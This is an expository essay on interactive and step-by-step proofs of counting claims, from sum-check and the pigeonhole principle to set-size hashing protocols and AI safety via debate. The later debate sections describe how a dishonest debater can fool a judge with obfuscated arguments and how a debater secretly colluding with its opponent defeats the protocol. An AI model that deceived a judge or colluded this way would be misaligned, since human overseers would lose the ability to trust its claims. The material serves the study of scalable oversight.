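The judge needs to combine the results for x = 0 and x = 1 with "or" instead of adding them. In lecture notes on Shamir's theorem, Wu replaces the sum P(0) + P(1) with 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)), which equals 1 if either or both values are 1, so slot 11 would count only once. But like "for all", each "or" can double the degrees, and after 100 steps the prover's polynomials would be too long to send. Shamir avoided this by adding variables. The notes instead replace P with (1 − x)P(0) + xP(1), which has the same values at 0 and 1 but only degree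 1 in x. The parties do this for every remaining variable after each "or", adding a round each time. For 100-bit items and 99-bit slots, this comes to about 15,000 rounds, not counting the gates, compared with 100 for the size of A.

The exact size of the image can therefore be proved in principle, but this takes much more work. The three-part certificate doesn't need the exact size, because B only has to contain the image, have an efficient membership test and be smaller than A. Sometimes collisions exist but no such B is available, and the prover can then count pairs instead.

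### Knowing that a collision exists and finding one

A debater who can compute all these counts rarely needs the certificate, because the same ability is enough to find a collision. In the toy case, two items go to slots that begin with 0 and three go to slots that begin with 1. Only two slots begin with 1, so at least two of those three items must share a slot. Counting again shows that slot 10 receives one item and slot 11 receives two. With 99-bit slots, 99 such steps lead to a slot with more than one item, and splitting up its items in the same way isolates two of them. The debater can then show the pair to the judge, who checks it with two membership tests and two evaluations of f.

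The certificate is most useful when the totals are easy to establish but the counts inside smaller groups are not. The extreme case is a circuit that turns n bits into n − 1 bits. It has 2^n possible inputs and at most 2^(n−1) outputs, so a judge can be certain of a collision by counting the output wires, without using sum-check. Finding the collision may still be infeasible for both the debaters and the judge.

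In 1994 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined PPP ("polynomial pigeonhole principle"), a class of search problems whose solutions exist by the pigeonhole principle. PPP contains every search problem that reduces efficiently to this one: given a circuit from n bits to n bits, find either an input with the all-zero output or two different inputs with the same output. If no input gives zero, the 2^n inputs have only 2^n − 1 possible outputs, so two inputs must share an output. Anyone can check a proposed answer quickly.

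In *PPP-Completeness with Connections to Cryptography*, Sotiraki, Zampetakis and Zirdelis (2018) recount Papadimitriou's reason for thinking that some of these problems are hard. If all of them had efficient algorithms, there could be no one-way permutations, which are rearrangements of the n-bit strings that are easy to compute but hard to undo. To find the input that a permutation sends to a target t, we can build a circuit that computes the permutation and then flips each output bit where t has a 1. This circuit outputs all zeros only on the input we want. It has no collisions, because the permutation has none, so that input is the only solution to the search problem.

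Finding collisions in hash functions belongs to a subclass called PWPP, in which the output is at least one bit shorter than the input. Sotiraki and colleagues constructed a family of hash functions from systems of linear equations and proved that its collision problem is as hard as any in PWPP. An efficient method for finding a collision in every function of the family would therefore find one in any circuit that shortens its input. The result concerns the hardest functions in the family, so it doesn't by itself show that a randomly chosen one is secure.

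A large surplus of items can make the search easier. Czyżewska and colleagues study a version in which each item is a subset of m columns of numbers and its slot is the sum of those columns modulo q. When m is only slightly more than the number of output bits, they know of no algorithm much faster than brute force. When m is δ times that number, their algorithm divides the exponent in the running time by log δ, up to a constant factor. The algorithm applies the pigeonhole principle repeatedly. From two lists of W sums each, it forms W² combined sums and sorts them into at most W classes by their remainders. One class must contain at least W sums, and the algorithm passes W of these on to the next stage. Eventually the remainders agree completely, which gives two explicit subsets in the same slot. The method depends on adding columns, so it doesn't carry over directly to arbitrary circuits.

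Researchers have used sum-check to give evidence that some solutions are hard to find even though they are guaranteed to exist. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of strategies, possibly random ones, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For two players, finding one is equivalent to a problem called End-of-Line. The problem uses an enormous network of arrows in which each node has at most one arrow in and one out. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find the end of a path or another start. This too is a pigeonhole problem. Suppose each node maps to the node its arrow points to, and each end maps to itself. No node maps to the given start, so some two nodes must map to the same place, and any such pair is an end and the node before it.

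Choudhuri and colleagues built a network in which following a path counts the solutions of a formula. Each node on the path contains a partial result and a sum-check proof that the result is correct. A short computation leads from one node to the next, and the last node contains the total. The path has exponentially many nodes, so following it to the end one node at a time is impractical.

A node can't contain a live conversation, so the proofs have to be written out. The construction does this with the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces each of the verifier's random points with a hash of the messages so far. Hashing is meant to keep the prover from fitting a polynomial to a known point, because changing the polynomial also changes the point.

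The proofs must also stay short. If the proof for each sum contained the proofs for its two halves, the length would double at every level. Choudhuri and colleagues instead compute enough smaller sums to determine the sum-check polynomial for the next level, hash that polynomial to get a point, and prove one more small sum at that point. They can then discard the earlier proofs. It must also be infeasible to find a second valid proof for any stage, because a second proof could create a false end to the path.

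Anyone with an efficient method for finding Nash equilibria could therefore either count the solutions of any formula or break Fiat–Shamir as applied to sum-check. The weak point is the assumption that hashing is secure here, and later work has relied on better-supported assumptions instead. Jawale and Khurana (2020), in *Lossy Correlation Intractability and PPAD Hardness from Sub-exponential LWE*, derived the security of hashing in this setting from the assumption that "learning with errors", the problem of solving linear equations with small random errors, takes close to exponential time. Chen, Freitag and colleagues (2025), in *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness*, used a related construction to show that equilibria are hard to find if learning with errors merely has no polynomial-time solution and a widely believed assumption from complexity theory holds.

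### How long a step-by-step proof has to be

A debater could give the judge an ordinary written proof to check line by line instead of holding a conversation. The proof's length depends heavily on which steps the judge accepts, and the pigeonhole principle is the standard example of this.

The pigeonhole formula describes h + 1 pigeons and h holes, with a variable for each combination of pigeon and hole. One clause for each pigeon requires it to be in some hole, and other clauses forbid any two pigeons from sharing a hole. No assignment satisfies all the clauses, and the task is to prove this. The formula's size depends on the number of holes, not the number of bits in a hole's label, so a formula for 2^99 holes is enormous.

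Resolution is a proof system whose only rule infers "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle. Nordström and de Rezende (2023) state the theorem in exponential form in *Lecture 20*, where the length is at least 2^(δh) for some positive constant δ and all large enough h. Each step is easy to check, but when h is large a proof has far too many steps to check them all.

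Pavel Pudlák's proof, as presented by Nordström and de Rezende, turns this into a courtroom game that resembles a debate. The Defendant claims to have fitted all the pigeons into the holes. The Prosecutor asks questions such as "Is pigeon 3 in hole 7?", writes down the answers, and may cross some out later. The Prosecutor wins once the notes contain an explicit contradiction, either two pigeons in one hole or a pigeon in none. The Prosecutor follows an instruction book with a page for every set of notes that might arise. Any resolution proof can be converted into such a book with about as many pages as the proof has lines, so proving that the book must be long proves that the resolution proof must be long too.

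Pudlák's Defendant starts by secretly placing a random quarter of the pigeons in random holes. For any other pigeon, the Defendant answers "no" until the notes rule out half of the holes, then picks a free hole for it. Before winning, the Prosecutor must have detailed notes on about a quarter of the pigeons at once. The random placements make so many different sets of notes possible that the book needs exponentially many pages.

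A single trial is nevertheless short. The Prosecutor can always win by asking whether each pigeon is in each hole, which takes h(h + 1) questions, or 10,100 for 100 holes. The book is long because it has to cover every possible series of answers, while the jury hears only one. Debate has the same advantage over a written proof. This advantage doesn't help when there are 2^99 holes, because even one trial would be too long.

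Adding more pigeons doesn't make short resolution proofs possible. Buss and Turán (1988) proved an exponential lower bound on proof size even when the pigeons outnumber the holes by a constant factor, such as two to one, in *Resolution Proofs of Generalized Pigeonhole Principles*. Raz describes later results that cover any number of pigeons, with a bound of roughly 2^(h^(1/3)) for h holes, in *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds*.

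Some stronger systems also need exponentially long proofs. *On small-depth Frege proofs for PHP* (Håstad, 2024) shows this for systems in which each line is a formula with up to d alternating layers of connectives. The proof length must be exponential in h^(c/d), for some constant c. Deeper formulas permit shorter proofs, but at any fixed depth the length is still exponential in a power of h.

Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, showed that short proofs are still impossible in general when lines can also state whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. The theorem covers a version of the principle in which each pigeon's hole number is written in binary. With 2^32 holes, about 4.3 billion, any such proof needs more than e^128 lines, or roughly 4 × 10^55. Braun had substantial help from AI models, and the result was checked by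 computer in Lean.

The proof is short, however, if the judge can add inequalities and round the result. In this system, called cutting planes, true is 1 and false is 0. Let x, y and z represent the claims that three different pigeons are in a particular hole. No two pigeons can share the hole, so x + y ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1 and x + z ≤ 1. Adding these gives 2(x + y + z) ≤ 3, and since x + y + z is a whole number, it is at most 1. Hirsch repeats this for larger groups to show that each hole contains at most one pigeon. Adding up the holes then gives at most h pigeons, while adding up the pigeons gives at least h + 1. Reaching this contradiction takes a polynomial number of steps.

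Another way is to use extended resolution, which is resolution plus the ability to introduce a new variable as shorthand for a formula. Stephen Cook used this in the 1970s to remove one pigeon and one hole at a time. If a remaining pigeon is in the removed hole, it moves to the hole that the removed pigeon occupied. The new variables describe the new arrangement, which obeys the same rules, and the process continues until two pigeons have only one hole. Cook's proof has on the order of h^4 brackets. Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, reduced this to about (5/2)h³ in the standard proof format for automated solvers, or around 2.5 million brackets for 100 holes.

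Ordinary textbook logic, which allows formulas of any depth but no abbreviations, seemed to need exponentially long proofs of the pigeonhole principle, because expanding Cook's abbreviations roughly triples the length of the formulas at every stage. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) avoids this by using formulas that compute, in binary, how many holes the first k pigeons occupy, and proving that this number rises as k increases. A method of addition that postpones the carries keeps the formulas short. Buss roughly estimated the total size at h^20, which is polynomial but hardly practical.

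A program may fail to find a short proof even when one exists. Grosof and colleagues point out that leading solvers essentially search only for resolution proofs of these formulas, so they take exponential time on a problem that a person can settle by counting the pigeons and the holes.

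## A set has at least K members: checking approximate size by random hashing

Many arguments that cite an exact count would still hold with a rough one. If a conclusion requires at least 1,000 solutions and a formula has 5,000, the exact number doesn't matter. In 1986 Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser published a method for such cases, now called the set lower bound protocol. A single prover can use it to convince a judge that a set has at least K members rather than K/2 or fewer. The protocol guarantees nothing for sizes in between, but the judge needs only the membership test, not a polynomial or a formula.

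A list of K members would prove the same claim, but 2^60 strings are too many to read out. Random sampling doesn't help if the set is sparse. Rubinfeld and Lin (2026), in *Lecture 9*, point out that the number of samples needed grows with the ratio of all strings to members. If 2^60 of the 2^100 strings of 100 bits belong to the set, the judge would have to draw about a trillion strings to hit one member. In the protocol, the judge instead sets the prover a search that is more likely to succeed if the set is large.

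### A raffle with random tickets

A hash function assigns one of M values to every possible item. Each round of the protocol has three steps:

1. The judge picks a random hash function h and a random target value y, and sends both to the prover.
2. The prover looks for a member x of the set with h(x) = y, and sends it.
3. The judge checks that x passes the membership test and that h(x) equals y.

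A random hash function assigns each member of the set a value. The larger the set, the more likely it is that the prover can find a member that hashes to the target value. The prover cannot cheat by presenting any other element, because the judge checks that the element is in the set and hashes to the target.

A completely random function on 2^100 strings would be far too long to write down, but the judge needs only pairwise independence. This means that for any two different items, all M² combinations of their hash values are equally likely, though the values of three or more items may be related.

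The judge can build such a function from coin tosses. For each bit of the hash value, the judge tosses a coin for every input bit to decide whether to include it, then takes the parity of the included bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1, otherwise 0). One more toss decides whether to flip the result. Two different strings differ in at least one position, and including or excluding that position changes whether their parities agree, so the parities agree with probability 1/2. The last toss makes each string's hash bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. Eleven hash bits give 2,048 possible values, and for 100-bit strings the whole function takes 1,111 coin tosses.

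The judge must settle what counts as a member before drawing the hash function h. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, note that any fixed function that shortens its input enough sends every member of some large set to the same value. A debater who could change the membership rule after seeing h and y could admit an item that h maps to y in each round.

### Why a larger set wins more often

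If K = 1,024, M = 2,048 and the set has only 512 members, each member hits the target with probability 1/2,048. The chance that at least one does is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is 512/2,048, or 1/4, no matter how much computing power is available.

If the set has 1,024 members, the same sum is 1/2, but it overstates the prover's chance because it counts a round with two winning members twice. We can correct for this by subtracting, for each pair of members, the chance that both win. There are 523,776 pairs, and by pairwise independence each has a chance of 1/2,048², so we subtract slightly less than 1/8 in total. The result is a lower bound because a round with j winning members is now counted j − j(j − 1)/2 times, which is never more than 1. The prover therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. If the set has more than 1,024 members, the prover can ignore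 the extra ones, so the same bound holds.

If a is the size of the set divided by M, the prover succeeds with probability between a − a²/2 and a. When K isn't a power of two, Arora and Barak choose M as a power of two between 2K and 4K. The prover then succeeds with probability at least (3/4)K/M if the set has K members, and at most (1/2)K/M if it has K/2.

One round is weak evidence because the success probabilities in the two cases, 3/8 and 1/4, are close together. The judge can instead run 1,000 rounds with fresh random choices and accept the claim if at least 313 succeed. A prover can expect at least 375 successes if the set has 1,024 members, and at most 250 if it has 512. By standard bounds on repeated trials, the probabilities of rejecting the larger set and accepting the smaller one are each below 1 in 5,000. With 2,000 rounds and a threshold of 625, they are each below 1 in 25 million.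 Unlike sum-check, the protocol can reject an honest prover, so completeness holds only with high probability.

The judge can send all 1,000 questions at once, because seeing one question doesn't help answer another. The exchange then takes two messages, however long the strings are, whereas sum-check takes a round for every variable.

Fortnow's *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge* describes the original version, in which the judge sends ℓ hash functions and ℓ² targets, and the prover needs only one match. With ℓ = 40, a set of the claimed size fails the test with probability at most 1/32. But the bound on cheating is useful only when the set is more than ℓ³ = 64,000 times smaller than claimed. Counting successes against a threshold reduces this factor to two.

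### Sequences of members

Counting sequences of members instead of single members also separates the two cases. If members may repeat, a set of 1,024 has 2^200 sequences of length 20 and a set of 512 has 2^180, so the gap grows from a factor of two to about a million. Aiello and Hastad, in *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Languages Can Be Recognized in Two Rounds*, prove that with N items and M hash values, the prover succeeds with probability at least 1 − M/N and at most N/M. These bounds suit wide gaps. If the judge asks for a single sequence and uses 2^190 hash values, the larger set passes with probability at least 1,023/1,024 and the smaller one with probability at most 1/1,024. The judge makes only 20 membership tests.

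The drawback is that the prover has to find a sequence with the right hash value, and only about one in 2^190 has it. Splitting the sequences into halves and matching them up reduces the work to about 2^100 steps, which is still far too many. With 1,000 separate rounds, the prover only has to compute about a million hash values. Long sequences are therefore useful in theorems, where the prover has unlimited computing power, but a real debater would much rather play many rounds.

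Shorter sequences can make the comparison more precise. If one set is 10% smaller than another, it has less than half as many sequences of length 7, since 0.9^7 is about 0.48. For a difference of 1%, the sequences must have length 69. Repeating the check can also distinguish the sets if the judge uses 10K hash values, because a set of K members then succeeds in at least 9.5% of rounds and a set of 0.9K in at most 9%. Telling these rates apart with the same reliability as before takes more than 200,000 rounds. Neither method can detect a difference of one string in 2^100, so a conclusion that depends on a single item still needs sum-check or another exact method.

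### The judge needs only the membership test

The judge only computes hash values and runs the membership test on items that the prover returns. The test can be a formula, a program or an expert who reads the item and says yes or no. The protocol therefore works with any oracle or, in complexity theory terms, it relativizes. Sum-check does not relativize, because its last step requires the formula itself.

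The judge doesn't even need to recognise members unaided, as long as the prover can supply a witness for each one. This makes it easy to bound the number of occupied slots from below, though counting them with sum-check is awkward. The prover returns a slot y with the right hash value and an item x that f sends to y, and the judge checks both. The prover gains nothing if several items share a slot, because the hash function applies to the slot, not the item. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a task of this kind.

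### Why "at most K" is harder for one prover

The hashing protocol cannot show that a set has at most K members, because a prover who wants the set to look small can choose not to return members it could easily find, and the judge cannot tell this from an honest failure to find them.

A cleverer protocol can't verify an upper bound on the set's size either if the judge can only test membership. Suppose a judge who makes at most 1,000 tests on 100-bit strings usually accepts "at most 1,024 members" from an honest prover when the set is empty. Now put 2,048 members in random places, and let the prover behave exactly as if the set were empty. The judge will notice a difference only if a test hits a member, which has probability at most 1,000 × 2,048/2^100, or about 1.6 × 10^−24. The judge will therefore accept the false claim almost as often as the true one.

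Adding provers who all want the claim accepted doesn't help, since they can all pretend that the set is empty. *Complexity-Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems* (Fortnow, 1989) extended the 1988 oracle theorem to several provers, showing that there is an oracle relative to which some claims in coNP have no interactive proof even with multiple provers who cannot communicate during the protocol.

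If the judge has a formula, one prover can establish an upper bound with sum-check, but probably not in a fixed number of messages. Appending enough unused bits to a formula turns each solution into 2K solutions. The new formula has either no solutions or at least 2K, so even a rough upper bound would prove that the original formula has none. Wu shows that if one prover could prove this in a fixed number of messages, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, as it would for exact counts.

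### A secret member of the set

Fortnow found a one-prover protocol for upper bounds on a set's size. It works if the judge has a random member c of the set and the prover knows nothing else about c. The judge picks a random hash function h, sends the prover h and h(c), and asks it to name c. If the set is small compared with the number of hash values, c is probably the only member that hashes to h(c), and a powerful prover can identify it. If the set is large, many members share that hash value and the prover has to guess.

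With 8,192 hash values, a prover whose set has 1,024 members succeeds at least 87.5% of the time. Each of the other 1,023 members collides with c with probability 1/8,192, so the chance that any of them does is at most 12.5%. For a set of about a million, Aiello and Hastad's bound limits the prover's success to roughly 4%. On average, about 128 other members share c's hash value in that case, and the bound also allows for rounds in which far fewer do.

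This check requires the judge to have a random member of the set and keep it secret. Fortnow was studying proofs that come with a simulator, a program that produces realistic transcripts of the conversation along with the verifier's coin tosses. When the simulator works as intended, those coin tosses are a random member of the set. A judge with only a membership test would have to get a member some other way. It could draw random strings until one passes the test, but that is practical only if the set is so dense that sampling would measure its size directly. A debater could supply a member, but it would not be secret from that debater.

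Fortnow also combined the two protocols so that a single prover can show that one set is much larger than another. The prover gives a lower bound for the larger set and an upper bound for the smaller one, so the judge needs a secret random member of the smaller set.

### An opponent can supply the upper bound

When two debaters compete, checking an upper bound on a set's size doesn't require a secret. Suppose Alice claims that a set has at most 1,024 members and Bob denies it. The judge asks only Bob for a proof. He must show that the set has at least 2,048 members, using the lower bound protocol with 4,096 hash values, and Alice wins if he fails.

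If the set has 1,024 members or fewer, Bob succeeds in each round with probability at most 1/4, and his chance of reaching 313 successes in 1,000 rounds is below 1 in 5,000. If it has 2,048 or more, he can succeed in each round with probability at least 3/8, and his chance of falling short of 313 is then below 1 in 5,000. Between those sizes, either debater may win.

Alice doesn't have to trust Bob, because he cannot invent members, but the judge depends completely on Bob for protection against Alice. When 2,048 members are scattered among 2^100 strings, the judge has almost no chance of finding one, and learns about them only if somebody who can find them has a reason to produce them. If Bob searches poorly or is secretly helping Alice, the judge will accept "at most 1,024" however large the set is. A lower bound is safer in this respect, since it holds even if every debater is dishonest.

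The two kinds of bound together are enough to compare sets. Suppose Alice claims that A is much larger than B. She names a number K and must prove that A has at least 4K members, in a test she would almost certainly fail if A had 2K or fewer. Bob can then try to prove that B has at least 2K members, in a test he would almost certainly fail if B had K or fewer. Alice wins only if she passes her test and Bob does not pass his.

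If A is at least four times as large as B, Alice can choose K to be the size of B. She will then almost certainly pass her test, and Bob will almost certainly fail his. Suppose instead that Alice is lying and A is no larger than B. If A has 2K members or fewer, Alice will almost certainly fail her test. If A has more than 2K members, so does B, and Bob can prove it. Whatever K Alice chooses, one of the two tests catches the lie with probability above 4,999/5,000, assuming that Bob can find the members of B. With tests that can detect a 10% difference, the same argument works when A is only about 1.24 times as large as B.

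Let A be a set of items and B the set of slots. If every item has a slot in B, a successful comparison of the sets' sizes proves that two items share a slot. A must be substantially larger than B, but A and B can be sets whose membership only an oracle can decide.

### What the debaters have to find

For a set of 1,024 listed items, the prover's work is trivial. For a large set without a list, the prover has to search for a member with the right hash value. When a formula defines the set, the parity conditions are extra brackets in that formula, so in each round the prover searches for a solution to a slightly longer formula. This can be very hard, but it is less demanding than what sum-check requires, because the prover never has to count.

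A debater can be confident about the size of a set but unable to find a single member. Consider the 256-bit strings whose digest, under a secure cryptographic hash function, begins with 200 zeros. If the digests behave like random strings, there should be about 2^56 of them, but nobody knows a practical way to find one. An honest debater therefore couldn't prove that there are at least 2^50, or refute an opponent who claimed there are at most 2^49.

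The judge also has a lot of work to do if each membership test takes an hour of an expert's time, since a prover with 1,024 members returns about 400 items in 1,000 rounds. In a debate, though, the judge can check the hash values by computer and let the opponent choose one returned item to dispute. If the prover needed false members to reach the threshold, an expert can expose the lie by judging just one of them. This works only if the opponent can recognise a false member.

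The parties must agree on exactly one way to write each item. If a set has 512 members but the judge accepts two spellings of each, the prover has 1,024 strings to try against the hash and passes as easily as an honest prover whose set has 1,024 members.

Goldwasser and Sipser's application shows why the choice of items matters. They wanted to show that a verifier never needs to keep its coin tosses secret. Secrecy matters in the test where the verifier scrambles one of two networks and asks which one it was, and Arora and Barak explain how to replace the secret with a count. The items are all the networks that relabelling the points of either original can produce, and there should be twice as many if the originals differ. This ratio can fail when a network is symmetric, because some relabellings leave it unchanged. A triangle on three labelled points looks the same however we relabel it,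 while a path through three points has three versions, depending on which point is in the middle. A triangle and a path therefore produce four networks, and two paths produce three, which is too small a difference for the basic test. The solution is to count pairs, each consisting of a network and a relabelling that leaves it unchanged. The triangle has six such relabellings and each version of the path has two, so both contribute six items. The total is then 12 if the originals differ and 6 if they are the same.

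## Two debaters divide a disputed count in half until one item is left

Hashing can't detect a difference of one item, but two opposing debaters can, and the judge still needs only the membership test. Irving and colleagues described the method in 2018, using the example of counting the primes below 2^n. The fastest algorithm they knew for this takes about 2^(n/2) steps, but the judge only has to check whether one number is prime.

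### From a total to a single string

For a set of n-bit strings, the debate has four steps:

1. Alice states the total.
2. She states how many of these members have 0 as their next bit and how many have 1. The judge checks that the two numbers add up to her current claim.
3. Bob names the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice's number for that half becomes the current claim.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until one string is left. Alice must now be claiming either 1 (it is a member) or 0 (it isn't), and the judge runs the membership test to see whether she is right.

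Suppose Alice claims that the toy set has six members instead of five.

| Round | Strings in dispute | Alice's claim | Alice's split | True split | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all eight | 6 | 3 + 3 | 2 + 3 | strings beginning with 0 |
| 2 | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 0 + 2 | strings beginning with 00 |
| 3 | 000, 001 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 001 |

The judge tests 001, which fails the bracket (x1 or x2), and Alice loses. Splitting 6 into 2 + 4 wouldn't have helped her, because she would then have been claiming that all four strings beginning with 1 are members, and Bob would have led the judge to 100.

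If a total is false and two parts add up to it, at least one of the parts is false. If Bob knows the true counts, he can therefore keep the dispute on a false claim until the judge can check it directly. If Alice states the true total and splits it correctly every time, she wins whatever Bob does. With perfect play, the judge is therefore always right. For a formula with 100 variables, the judge does 100 additions and one membership test.

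### An opponent in place of a random field point

Sum-check starts from the same split, and the judge again has too little compute to pursue both claims. In the halving debate, Bob chooses which claim to pursue because he knows which one is false. The sum-check verifier instead replaces both with a single claim about a random field point.

The judge can't replace Bob by tossing a coin to choose each half, for the same reason that a sum-check verifier can't pick only 0 or 1. Any fixed strategy for Alice assigns 0 or 1 to every string, and choosing halves at random checks only one of these values. In the example, only the value for 001 is wrong, and three coin tosses reach it with probability 1/8. With n-bit strings, the probability of catching a single wrong value is 2^−n. If Alice's total is off by D, at least D of her values are wrong, so each run catches her with probability at least D/2^n.

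Unlike sum-check, the halving debate doesn't protect the judge if both debaters are dishonest. Its soundness error is zero when Bob plays perfectly, but if he is secretly helping Alice, he can steer the judge to a string she told the truth about.

### Why any membership test will do

The debaters only make claims about groups of ordinary strings, and the judge tests only one string, so a person's verdict can serve as the membership test. Suppose Alice claims that exactly 620 of 1,000 numbered papers support some conclusion. After ten rounds of halving, one paper is left, and an expert reads it to decide whether it supports the conclusion.

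The debaters do have to know what the expert would say about the other 999. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) model this by letting the debaters query the same oracle as the judge. In practice, the AI systems must predict human judgments accurately, and only the judge's queries take up a person's time.

The same method can settle disputes about any computation. When Alice split 6 into 3 + 3, she was in effect claiming that a program counting the members in order would reach 3 after the first four strings and 6 after the last. For another program, she would state everything in its memory at the halfway point. Bob says which half of the run contains the error, and they keep halving that part until they disagree about a single step, which the judge carries out.

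A program with S bits of memory can pass through only about 2^S different states before it repeats one and loops forever. About S rounds of halving are therefore enough, which is why debate can settle any question in PSPACE. Conversely, a PSPACE program can determine the winner of a debate of polynomial length by trying every possible debate in turn and reusing the same memory. Therefore DEBATE = PSPACE.

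This result relativizes, meaning that it still holds if the program can query an oracle, whatever the oracle computes. If the disputed step is a query, the judge makes the same query and compares the answers. Chen and colleagues contrast this with Shamir's theorem that IP = PSPACE, which does not relativize, and conclude that adding a second, competing prover can restore this property. The simplest example is the claim that no string passes an oracle's test. A single prover cannot in general prove this to an efficient judge, but in a debate, if the claim is false, the opponent can refute it by naming a string that passes.

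### A false split that neither debater can locate

This method depends on Bob knowing which half is wrong, but he may know only that the total is false. Suppose Alice claims that 91 has no divisors from 2 to 9, the whole numbers up to its square root. It has one, 7. She splits her claim into 0 divisors from 2 to 5 and 0 from 6 to 9. Bob picks the second group, then 6 and 7, then 7 alone, and the judge divides 91 by 7.

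*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) uses a much larger number, RSA-2048, to illustrate the "obfuscated arguments problem". RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit product of two large primes, published as a factoring challenge. Put as a count, Alice's claim is that it has 0 divisors from 2 up to its square root, but it has 1. She splits the claim into 0 + 0, and does the same in every later round.

Both debaters know that Alice is lying, because a fast test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But Bob doesn't know which of the two zeros is false. If he could always tell, his choices over about 1,024 rounds would reveal the smaller prime bit by bit, and much of modern encryption relies on that prime being infeasible to find. If he guesses, he will almost certainly lead the judge to a number that isn't a divisor, and Alice will win. She doesn't need to know where the error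 is either, since she can write 0 everywhere and nearly always be right.

The judge can't solve this by siding with a Bob who says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct count. Barnes and Christiano point out that every step the judge might check is correct in an honest argument, and almost every step is correct in an obfuscated one. They doubt that the factoring example would fool anyone, since Bob could explain that testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard. But in their experiments, people debated physics puzzles in front of other people, and Barnes and Christiano believed that obfuscated arguments that were hard to tell from honest ones could be built for every puzzle they had studied.

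An honest Alice can also lose because of this problem. Under any permutation of the n-bit strings, exactly half of all inputs lead to an output that begins with 0, which she can prove in one sentence. But the halving debate requires her to say how many of those inputs begin with 0 themselves, and for a complicated permutation she may have no practical way to find out. She could get a good estimate by sampling, but Bob would beat her if he had the exact number. Barnes and Christiano noticed the same difficulty with experts, whose reasons for believing something can look very different from any argument a layperson could check.

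They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only claims in the class MA, which have a short proof that an efficient, randomized judge can check. Some exact counts have such a proof, as the permutation shows, but theorists don't expect counts over 2^100 strings to have one in general.

### Honest debaters with limited time

The 2018 theorem places no limit on the work an honest debater may have to do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set a stricter standard called doubly-efficient debate. An honest debater should be able to win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge should do far less work than either debater.

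The halving debate meets this standard for any computation that the debaters can run. If the computation takes T steps and S bits of memory, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, the judge needs on the order of S log T, and the number of human judgments is constant. For example, to check a count over a million database records, Bob goes through the records once and notes the running total after each one. He can then look up which half is wrong in each of 20 rounds, and the judge checks one record. Alice's extra computing power doesn't help her, because two true parts can't add up to a false total.

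But if the count runs over 2^100 strings and the debaters know no shortcut, T is at least 2^100. The theorem then guarantees only that the honest debater's work isn't much more than T, and even T is impossible to carry out.

It also covers judges whose answers vary, as when different people judge the same question. Alice then states the probability of a "yes" at each step, and Bob can challenge her figure. The guarantee depends on a number K, which bounds how far small changes in these probabilities can shift the final result. If K is fixed, the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but even with K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A tighter analysis could presumably reduce this a great deal.

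Exact counts are the worst case for this theorem. If the answer for each of the 1,000 papers has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the total will be wrong slightly more than half the time, so K has to be above 500. The theorem saves effort only when K is well below the square root of T, which is about 32 for a computation of 1,000 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same point about the question of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, where one mistake reverses the result. They doubt that such a question is worth asking when the answers are fuzzy.

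### Questioning copies of a debater

Cross-examination came out of experiments with human debaters in 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report that informal debates were unreliable even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters changed the subject or, once the rules forced them to defend a particular statement, claimed to have meant whatever was convenient. The researchers therefore let each side question copies of its opponent from the moment the opponent made the statement. The copies can't communicate and have no access to later parts of the debate. This is easy with AI systems, since a copy is another run of the same model with the later messages removed.

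In a count, Bob's most obvious use for a copy of Alice is to settle what is being counted. He can ask it, for example, whether a paper with mixed results supports the conclusion. The copy doesn't know which paper the dispute will end on, so Alice can't adjust the definition to suit that paper.

Cross-examination can also replace the rounds of halving. Alice's false total of 6 corresponds to a table of running totals, and the true totals are different:

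| After string | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| True total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Bob points to 001. The judge asks one copy of Alice for the total after 000 and another for the total after 001, gets 0 and 1, and tests whether 001 is a member. With 100-bit strings, the table would be far too long to write down, but the copies must answer as if it existed, because Bob could show the judge any two answers that contradict each other. This is why cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes claims whose only known witness is exponentially long. Like the 2018 theorem, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

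When the whole argument is short enough to write down, Alice can write it out, and Bob can point to the first line that doesn't follow. The judge then checks only that line. The pigeonhole proof for 100 holes, which has 2.5 million brackets, would be short enough for this.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how few bits the judge needs to read. Suppose a circuit with 65,536 gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output is wrong given its inputs. The judge reads 16 bits to identify the gate and three more for its output and two inputs, for a total of 19. The paper proves that, for an input of length n, a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. It too assumes all-powerful debaters.

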